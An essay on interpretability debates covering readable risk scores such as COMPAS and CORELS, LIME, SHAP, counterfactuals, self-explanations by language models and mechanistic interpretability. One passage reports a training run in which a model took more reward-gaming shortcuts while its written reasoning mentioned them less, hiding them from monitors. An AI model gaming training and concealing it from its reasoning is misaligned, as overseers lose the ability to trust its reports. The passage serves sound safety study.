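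The argument over race shows the effects of secrecy. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. It also fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that being black raised a person's score even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, doubted the second finding. They looked at the lowest scores at each age, mostly those of people with no criminal record. If the score depended on age as the company's guide stated, these lowest scores would fall by the same amount each year. But they fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Black defendants in the data were younger, so in a model that gets the effect of age wrong, that effect can easily look like an effect of race.

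Rudin and colleagues couldn't confirm their reconstruction of one term in the company's formula without the formula itself, which the company could have published. The company answered that its guide had given only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) pointed out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the informal description was an equation.

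The CORELS list produces a similar racial gap in false alarms, but anyone can see where the gap comes from. The list uses age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data were younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can therefore argue about whether a court should use age and past arrests at all without first working out what is in the model, although this doesn't make the list fair.

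People who read the list can also find other faults, such as that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with three. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list, but value it as a model that people can criticise.

### Typing errors

Rudin's argument about data-entry errors applies even if the secret formula is a good one. Someone has to type in the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. Suppose there are 130 items and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a form contains no errors is 0.99 to the power of 130, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would have at least one error.

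The company's reply weakens this argument considerably. Most of the items assess what help a person needs, and equivant says the risk score itself has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the score for violent offences uses at most 26 items. By the same calculation, an error that could affect the score would appear on 23% of forms with 26 items, 6% with six, and 3% with the three inputs of the CORELS list. The 1% error rate per item is also an assumption, and many errors would be too small to change anyone's risk category. A shorter form is still safer, but by much less than the first calculation suggests.

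A better argument for readable models is that they let people work out whether an error changed the result. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, noticed a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He could show that the answer was wrong, but not that it had changed his score, because he didn't know how the score was calculated. With the CORELS list, he could have corrected the answer and worked out the new result himself.

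Short public scores can also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a very simple scoring system. The system was readable enough for someone to find the error, but nobody did before the court released him and he killed a bystander while awaiting trial.

### Readable by whom?

Engineers, judges and defendants don't read models equally well. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) accept much of Rudin's case, including the warning that explanations from a separate model may not be reliable enough for medicine. But they object that Rudin's definition of interpretability mainly serves people with technical training and knowledge of the field. Developers who add explanations afterwards can at least adapt them to different audiences, whereas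 a readable model comes in one form.

People can also misread a model they can see. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and tried to name the most important feature. They tended to pick the one in the top question, which isn't always right, because the two branches below it may mostly lead to the same verdicts. Sokol and Vogt think transparency is necessary for understanding, but that understanding also takes some reasoning.

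Software can do this reasoning. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, a program can find two neighbouring end points with different verdicts and report the one answer that separates them, which gives the refused applicant a counterfactual explanation. The program produces this explanation after training, but the explanation is true because it comes from the tree itself and not from a second model that imitates it. Sokol and Vogt conclude that the source of an explanation matters more than when someone produces it. This seems right, and it makes Rudin's position more precise. Her objection is really to using a second model to explain the first, and a readable model may still need explaining.

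Rudin partly agrees. A lender could use a list of several hundred conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, and show the applicant only one that applied, such as a recent late payment together with a high share of late accounts. This explanation is short and completely faithful, but its usefulness is limited because another condition may also apply, and an applicant who fixes the first problem could be refused again.

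Even someone who follows a model perfectly may not get the kind of explanation they wanted. A 19-year-old defendant can see that the CORELS list uses his age and sex to predict that he will be arrested. This explains what caused the output, but not why young men are arrested more often, and Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and shouldn't guide policy. It also doesn't justify holding his age against him. The court has to supply that justification, though a readable model makes it easier to ask for one.

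### Medicine and images

Medicine is a harder test for Rudin's view, because the most impressive results there come from neural networks that read images. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) defends interpretable models for clinical use, but with conditions. Doctors use many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, so Grote doesn't regard opacity as bad in itself. Grote's concern is that opacity can make it harder to judge whether a model will work outside the conditions in which its developers trained it, and to decide when a doctor should overrule it. For example, some networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays had relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Someone who could see this would know not to trust those networks at another hospital.

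Some philosophers would skip the question of how a model works and test it in clinical trials, as researchers test drugs. Grote thinks trials are valuable but not sufficient, because a model's performance carries over to new places less reliably than a drug's. One network beat specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease but then couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand where the lighting was poor. A readable model might have had the same trouble, so the example shows the limits of trials more than the benefits of readability.

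Grote distinguishes a strong version of Rudin's view, which calls for simple models such as small trees, from a moderate one, which allows neural networks with some interpretable parts. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible for medical images. The main example of the moderate version is a mammogram network built by a team that includes Rudin. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some training images, and the developers penalised the network during training for using irrelevant parts of the picture. For a new image, the network highlights a region, compares it with typical examples it has learned and estimates the chance of cancer. Radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91 on this task, and the network was about seven points lower.

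Grote still prefers this approach, reasoning that a stable model that doctors understand fairly well is safer than one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. But it isn't yet clear how the mammogram network compares with an unrestricted one, or whether it leads doctors to make fewer mistakes. Grote accepts that if the unrestricted network found many more cancers, the choice between them would be a value judgment.

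Grote also asks whether it matters if developers build the highlighting into the last layers of a network or add it afterwards. It matters in at least one way, because highlighting added afterwards can be wrong without affecting the prediction, whereas in the mammogram network the comparison with typical examples helps produce the prediction. But the network also learns what counts as similar. The layers that do this are as hard to read as those of any other network, so a doctor can see which earlier lump the network matched to this one without knowing why it treated them as alike.

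## The view that a complex model can be explained after training

Contrary to Rudin's advice, many researchers and companies let developers use whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain its outputs one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) begin *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by observing that on large modern datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. A lender that gave up such a model for a readable formula might refuse more people who would have repaid.

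The case rests on flexibility as well as accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) want a method that needs only a model's outputs. Such a method works on any model, including future ones, so a company can compare two very different models using the same kind of explanation. The explanation can also use different terms from the model. A program that sorts documents may represent each word as a long list of numbers, but its users can still get an explanation in words.

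Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

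Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest that someone who gets an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better one. In their view, none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

### One refused applicant

Suppose the lender's neural network gives these scores to four applicants who differ only in debt and income. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

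| | Normal income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Normal debt | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| High debt | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The applicant with high debt and low income scores 0.2, so the lender refuses the loan. Relative to the applicant who scores 0.9, high debt alone lowers the score by 0.3 and low income alone lowers it by 0.2. Together they lower it by 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra drop is an interaction, meaning that each factor lowers the score more when the other is present. The main methods for producing a short explanation of the refusal handle this interaction differently.

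### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues call their method LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has four steps:

1. Describe the case using features that people understand, each of which can be present or absent. Here these are "high debt" and "low income".
2. Make many variants of the case by removing some of these features at random, and run the model on each variant.
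3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum with a limited number of terms.

The fitting step looks for the simple model g that minimises

sum over variants of [weight × (network's score − g's score)²] + penalty for complexity

The loan example has only four possible variants, counting the original. Suppose the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two variants with one feature removed have 0.5 each, and the variant with both removed has 0.2. The best fit is then

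score ≈ 1.00 − 0.44 × (high debt) − 0.34 × (low income)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The lender could tell the applicant that both counted against them, debt slightly more. The formula gives the applicant 0.22 instead of 0.2, and gives 1.00 to the person who really scored 0.9. The error is larger for that person because their case had the least weight.

This is deliberate, because Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, meaning the explanation should match the model's behaviour close to the case in question. But someone has to decide what counts as close. If the weight of the 0.9 case shrinks almost to zero, the two terms approach −0.5 and −0.4. If all four cases count equally, they are −0.4 and −0.3.

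With a more irregular model, this choice can reverse the explanation. Wachter and colleagues plot a score that rises and falls as a single input increases. Around the same point, a straight line fitted over one range slopes upward, while a line fitted over another slopes downward. They compare this to pointing a driver north, which is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no straight-line explanation will be faithful if the model bends sharply even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing users the result.

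### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For the refused applicant, the method starts with the person who scored 0.9 and changes one feature at a time until the description matches the applicant. The effect of each change depends on the order, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

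| Order of changes | Effect of high debt | Effect of low income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.9 to 0.6: −0.3 | 0.6 to 0.2: −0.4 |
| Income, then debt | 0.7 to 0.2: −0.5 | 0.9 to 0.7: −0.2 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The averages add up to −0.7, exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging has divided the interaction equally between debt and income. For a model with M inputs, the value for input i is

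φᵢ = sum over sets S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

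Lundberg and Lee's version is called SHAP. They proved that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties, and the 0.22 above already violates the first. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights would make LIME produce Shapley values.

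The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. A network can't run without a figure for debt, so a missing figure has to be replaced with another value. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has high debt but a normal income, the starting score is 0.6. Debt then gets 0 and low income gets the whole −0.4. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they come from comparing the applicant with different people.

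### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter and colleagues propose telling the applicant how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. Here, the applicant would have scored 0.7 with normal debt or 0.6 with a normal income, so either change alone would have secured the loan.

A real network has too many possible inputs to list in a table, so a program has to search for an imaginary applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but gets the desired score. It minimises

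λ × (score of x′ − desired score)² + distance between x and x′

and keeps raising λ (lambda) until the score is close enough. This is much like training, except that training adjusts the network to fit the data, while the search leaves the network alone and adjusts the applicant. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then add up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few things.

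Their experiments show how such a search can go wrong. They trained a network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The records coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, the search changed black students to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race made no difference, because it describes only one way of changing the result.

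The refused applicant may also find the advice hard to follow. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs may score lower on time with the same employer, and the lender may have replaced the network by the time they reapply. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, and say a lender could promise to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. They also argue that a few counterfactuals reveal fewer of a company's secrets than publishing the model would. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

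### The methods answer different questions

If the lender raises the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the Shapley values and the LIME formula stay the same, because they describe the score rather than the decision. The counterfactuals change, because the applicant would now need both lower debt and a higher income.

Treating a Shapley value as a forecast is also risky. An applicant who saw −0.4 for debt might add 0.4 to their current score of 0.2 and expect 0.6 once the debt was gone, but the network would give 0.7. The two figures differ because the Shapley value averages the effect of debt over two situations, only one of which is the applicant's. If the threshold were 0.65, the applicant would wrongly conclude that paying off the debt wasn't enough.

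Wachter and colleagues say that local models like LIME's and counterfactuals are "generally incomparable". An analyst can't learn from a counterfactual whether the network is more sensitive to debt than to income, and an applicant can't learn from an attribution whether a pay rise would be enough. So we have to find out what people want to know before we can give them the account they need. If the applicant wants to know whether it is fair to penalise high debt this heavily, none of the three methods helps, because that question calls for a justification.

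### Does an explanation have to reproduce the model?

Rudin objects that a second model used to explain the original can't match it everywhere, because if it did, people wouldn't need the original. Some of the second model's explanations must therefore be wrong. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't trust the explanation or the original model.

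A second model may produce the same outputs as the original but compute them differently. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and doesn't use race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. The resulting explanation would be that a defendant was predicted to be arrested because he is black, which is false of the original model.

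The argument about perfect fidelity works against a second model that is supposed to replace the first one everywhere, but an explanation of one decision doesn't need to do that. Anyone with access to the network can check the claim "With normal debt, this applicant would have scored 0.7" by running the network once. The claim leaves out nearly everything about the network, including what it does with other applicants, but that doesn't make it false. LIME is more exposed to the objection because it does fit a second model, which can be slightly wrong even about this applicant, though the lender can measure the error.

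The race example is harder to answer because it shows that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. A counterfactual that changes only race avoids this error, since a model that doesn't use race will give the same output. Shapley values can assign influence to race even in such a model, depending on how the software fills in missing inputs.

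For example, suppose a model uses only debt, and scores people 0.2 if their debt is high and 0.8 otherwise. Half of all applicants have high debt, but in the refused applicant's postcode 80% do, so the average score is 0.5 overall and 0.32 in that postcode. If the software fills in an unknown debt using applicants from the same postcode, adding the postcode lowers the expected score by 0.18 when it comes before debt in the order, and by nothing when it comes after. Averaging the two orders gives the postcode −0.09 and debt −0.21, even though the model never uses the postcode. If the software instead fills in debts from applicants in general, the postcode gets 0 and debt gets −0.30. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way, which takes account of how inputs are related, but then simplify it by assuming that inputs are independent, which gives the second result.

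An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out what people need to know. Rudin shows saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a correct explanation of one case reveals about the rest of the model. They start with all the models someone considers possible, such as all decision trees, and keep those that give the observed output for this case. Then they keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step narrows down what the model might predict for a random sample of other cases.

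An explanation produced after training is often uninformative if the possible models can be arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The gradient at one point, which shows how fast the output changes as each input changes, is uninformative about smooth functions in general. Counterfactuals have a similar problem. If the lender says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, it doesn't strictly follow that £46,000 would be, because a complex enough model could approve one and refuse the other. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one would at least show that no smaller change would have been enough, but Günther and colleagues point out that the search methods used in practice don't guarantee finding the closest one.

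The same explanations become informative if the possible models are limited, for instance to shallow trees or to functions that can't change too quickly. This partly supports Rudin, since post-hoc explanations are most reliable for models that are already simple in some way. But a function that changes slowly may still have millions of parameters, so a model can have informative explanations and still be impossible to read. The lender could also tell the applicant that it built the network so that more income never lowers the score. The applicant could then safely conclude that £46,000 would be enough too.

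### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked for US companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They expected the methods to pick out the same important features, rank them in the same order and agree on whether each one raised or lowered the output, but not to give the same numbers.

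The researchers then measured agreement among six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, and most pairs of methods put less than 10% of these words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). But two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, or essentially no agreement. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features, and possibly when the models were more complex.

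In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, often because of its theory or popularity. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents used personal rules of thumb to resolve such conflicts or had no way to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they met the problem at work.

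Some of this disagreement doesn't involve any mistake. The lender's old formula, score = 10 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments, is simple enough to check. Suppose one applicant earns 30,000 and has missed one payment, while applicants on average earn 40,000 and have missed 0.5 payments.

| Method | What it measures | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score for one more unit | +0.5 | −8 |
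| Gradient × input | Gradient times this applicant's value | +15 | −8 |
| Shapley values | Difference from the average applicant | −5 | −4 |

All three rows are correct, even though missed payments matter most in the top row and income matters most in the other two. Income also counts in the applicant's favor under one method and against them under another. Krishna and colleagues found that the two gradient methods in this table consistently disagreed on the criminal records.

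Later work has mostly tried to find out where disagreements come from. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of them to choices that users rarely see, such as what an absent feature means and which reference case the method uses. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified these choices, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help an analyst more than an applicant, who is unlikely to know which reference case to ask for, and it wouldn't stop a lender from choosing the method that makes its decisions look best.

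*GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. It attributes disagreement to interactions and to features that depend on each other. In the loan example, low income lowers the model's output by 0.2 for people with normal debt and by 0.4 for people with high debt. Within either group there is no interaction left to divide, which removes one source of disagreement. An explanation that gives both figures is longer but more useful than a single average.

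Changing the model can also change the explanation, even if the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared attributions across 24 datasets and found that they could differ substantially between models with identical predictions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but often differed between a tree-based model and a linear one. Two models can produce the same prediction by different calculations, so the attribution method isn't necessarily at fault. The reason a lender gives an applicant may therefore depend on which type of model the lender chose.

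### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Users can get an explanation from a large language model without any separate method, by asking it why it gave an answer. The reply is easy to read and often convincing, but that doesn't show that it describes how the model arrived at the answer.

One way to check an explanation is to test a prediction that follows from it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers had models edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, then measured whether the answer changed, how small the edit was, and whether it affected the words that people had marked as relevant. Only the first measures fidelity, because a model might edit exactly the words a person would choose and still give the same answer. If a language model refused the loan and then wrote that a normal income would have been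 enough, the lender could test this by resubmitting the application with a normal income.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a less direct test. The model answers a question with its own explanation supplied as supporting text, then rewrites the explanation, with as few changes as possible, to support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the same question using the rewritten version. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a changed answer mainly shows that the model follows the explanation it reads. A persuasive explanation could pass even if it had nothing to do with how the model first reached its answer.

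Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these steps can help the model work out its answer, so they may be a more reliable guide to how it got there. Safety researchers use them to check for problems, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that the steps aren't always faithful.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the safety of a recent model. One of the company's training runs accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. According to an analysis of the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*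 (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming rarer. This is close to Lipton's warning about developers who adjust explanations until people like them. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was useful for catching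 them, but the absence of a mention had become much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken a shortcut.

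## The view that neural networks can be explained like natural phenomena

Rudin and the designers of methods such as LIME disagree about what to do with a large neural network, but both assume that nobody can explain it as it stands. In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reject that assumption. Philosophers of science have long debated what counts as explaining a magnet, a disease or a living cell, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same accounts of explanation work for a network's output. On this view, people who call a network unexplainable usually mean that they can't understand the explanation.

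### One mammogram, four explanations

Erasmus and colleagues apply four accounts of explanation to a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. Suppose it labels one woman's image "dense".

A *deductive-nomological* explanation deduces an event from a law and some particular facts. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. For the mammogram, the premises are the pixel values, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that assigns the image to the most probable class. The classification "dense" follows from these premises by arithmetic. The weights of one network are hardly a law of nature, but Erasmus and colleagues require only "law-like" premises.

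An *inductive-statistical* explanation gives facts that make an event probable rather than certain. A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the risk of breast cancer, so it helps explain why a woman who carries it has the disease. An explanation of this kind explains why the network's label "dense" is probably right, but not why the network gave that label. In tests, the network agreed with experts on 87% of images when it chose only between dense and not dense. Facts about the training method and the training images make it likely that an expert would agree about this image too.

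A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces processes and the points where they interact. For example, noise cancellation works because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase. In the network, signals pass from layer to layer, and each unit combines the signals it receives, until the last layer gives a probability for each class.

*New mechanist* explanations list the parts of a system and what each part does, without gaps, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does. The parts could be layers, units or the computer's electronic circuits. Erasmus and colleagues would stop at layers and units unless the label turned out to depend on the hardware.

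### Why complexity doesn't make an explanation fail

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. Someone could replace the law about magnets with several more detailed laws that together imply it, then add the friction of the table and the ball's starting distance. The deduction would be harder to follow but still a deduction. Likewise, a mechanism with a million more parts is still a mechanism. A false premise does ruin an explanation, for instance the claim that salt dissolves only if someone has put a hex on it, but including a large network's many weights makes an explanation longer without making it false.

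The argument applies less neatly to statistical explanations, because a further fact can make the event less likely, and by the usual standard, facts that lower an event's probability can't explain it. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the explanation is then less successful but is still an explanation.

Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of weights that no one understands doesn't count as one. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, such as the ability to grasp it, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist can't. The explanation has to exist before anyone can understand it, and students often give explanations they don't yet understand.

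Erasmus and colleagues therefore distinguish three terms. *Explainability* is whether an explanation exists, *understandability* is whether a particular person can grasp it, and *interpretability* is whether someone can turn it into another explanation that is easier to understand. Explainability in this sense is a weak requirement. The lender's neural network is explainable as long as somebody has kept a copy of the weights, even if nobody can tell the refused applicant why they were refused.

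### Turning one explanation into another

By these definitions, LIME interprets an existing explanation that is too long to use, rather than explaining an unexplained model. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations in three ways, which can overlap.

A *partial* interpretation explains the same thing with different premises or different reasoning, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof of a known theorem. In a *total* interpretation, the thing explained changes as well. Suppose an explanation concludes that a variable v is relevant to classifying breast tissue, and a doctor doesn't know what v is. Replacing v with "radiologically white tissue" throughout gives a new explanation with a new conclusion, which the doctor can follow.

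*Local* and *global* are relative terms. One explanation is local compared with another if it covers only some of the outputs the other covers. For example, a network might learn to output the absolute value of a number, so that 3 and −3 both produce 3. For positive inputs, the output simply equals the input. This explanation is simpler than the absolute value rule and completely accurate for those inputs, but it doesn't cover −3.

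An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs, as LIME does for inputs close to one applicant's. An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the whole structure and changes only the form. For example, the lender's old formula can be rewritten as "start with 10 points, add one for every 2,000 of income and take off eight for each missed payment". Some people will find one version easier to follow than the other, just as they may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

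Developers can also train a decision tree to imitate a network. They can use the network to label as many examples as they like, so the tree can imitate it as closely as they want. But trees that closely imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and limiting their size makes the imitation worse. Erasmus and colleagues argued that accuracy conflicts with understanding but not with explanation, and that conflict applies here because larger trees are harder to understand.

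### Looking for mechanisms inside the network

Listing every unit and weight is the least informative kind of mechanistic explanation. Erasmus and colleagues mention that there may be higher-level explanations, in which particular layers or units have recognisable functions. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for these. Here "interpretability" names a research activity, not a property of the model, which may be as opaque as any other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says the aim is to explain how a model transforms and combines information across layers, as well as what information it represents. Researchers usually look for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that together produce some behaviour.

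Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability is necessary because explaining outputs one at a time doesn't reveal how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

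Kästner and Crook want *holistic* explanations, which cover what a network's parts do and how they work together. An explanation can be global without being holistic. For example, a chart of how income affects the lender's scores on average describes the model as a whole but leaves out its parts.

Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its units seemed to detect curves, and the team investigated them in several steps:

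1. For the units in the first five layers, they generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, then grouped the units by what these images showed, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves.
2. They followed the connections back from the curve units to find out which earlier units fed into them.
3. They tested the curve units on natural images, and on artificial ones with different colours and fills, to rule out the possibility that the units only recognised certain curved objects.
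4. They built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, according to their account of the mechanism, and found that it responded to images much as the original did.

According to the resulting explanation, the earliest units detect simple edges and stripes. Later units combine these into lines and rough curves, which still later units combine into full curves. A few sentences can therefore describe the work of about 50,000 parameters. The handmade copy is the best evidence for the explanation, because a copy based on a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have worked. Still, the explanation covers only one ability in the early layers of one network, so it is far from holistic.

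Critics doubt that anyone could do this for a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for recurring patterns instead of examining every parameter. Many units in InceptionV1, for instance, do the same job at different angles. Kästner and Crook accept that the research is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method found for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

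### A strange science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a "strange science". Its researchers study mathematical objects that people made, and can read every number in them exactly. But they still have to observe and experiment as biologists do, because knowing the numbers isn't enough to explain how a network solves a problem.

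Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the model itself, and not the larger software system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model, and not just to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- An experiment could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of fidelity. Suppose the absolute-value network computes g(x) + g(−x), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Someone might say that the network squares its input and then takes the square root. This explanation predicts every output correctly, so it has *behavioural faithfulness*. But it lacks *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires the intermediate steps to match, because the network never squares anything. The second model in Rudin's arrest example has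 the same fault, because it uses race and the original doesn't.

The condition about models and systems limits the view, because a chatbot may search the web, call other programs or run several models together. A full explanation of one network could leave much of the chatbot's behaviour unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that no explanation is best for every purpose. For example, someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

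### A spider, an ant and the number of legs

A recent study of Anthropic's language model Claude gives a good idea of what researchers now find. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns linked to words the model might say later. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would affect the final layer, both at the same place in the text and further on, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step,

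word scores = W × J × h

where W is the table the model itself uses to convert its final state into a score for every word. A high score means that the current state tends to make the model say that word at some point, even if it isn't about to do so.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example in which Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but the method detected its pattern partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. If the spider pattern had only reflected a calculation going on elsewhere, replacing it would have made no difference.

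Swapping the model's pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers seem to depend on the same pattern. In another test, the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers removed the most active patterns of this kind, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

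This is a causal explanation that the experiments could have refuted, but it doesn't show how the network gets from webs to "spider" or from "spider" to 8. It is also an approximative interpretation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, since J replaces all the later layers with one averaged step. Gurnee and colleagues call the method imperfect and incomplete. For example, it can find only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and many important concepts span several items.

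### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis hadn't corrected for the many places a scanner measures. If each place has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 of them will produce about 50.

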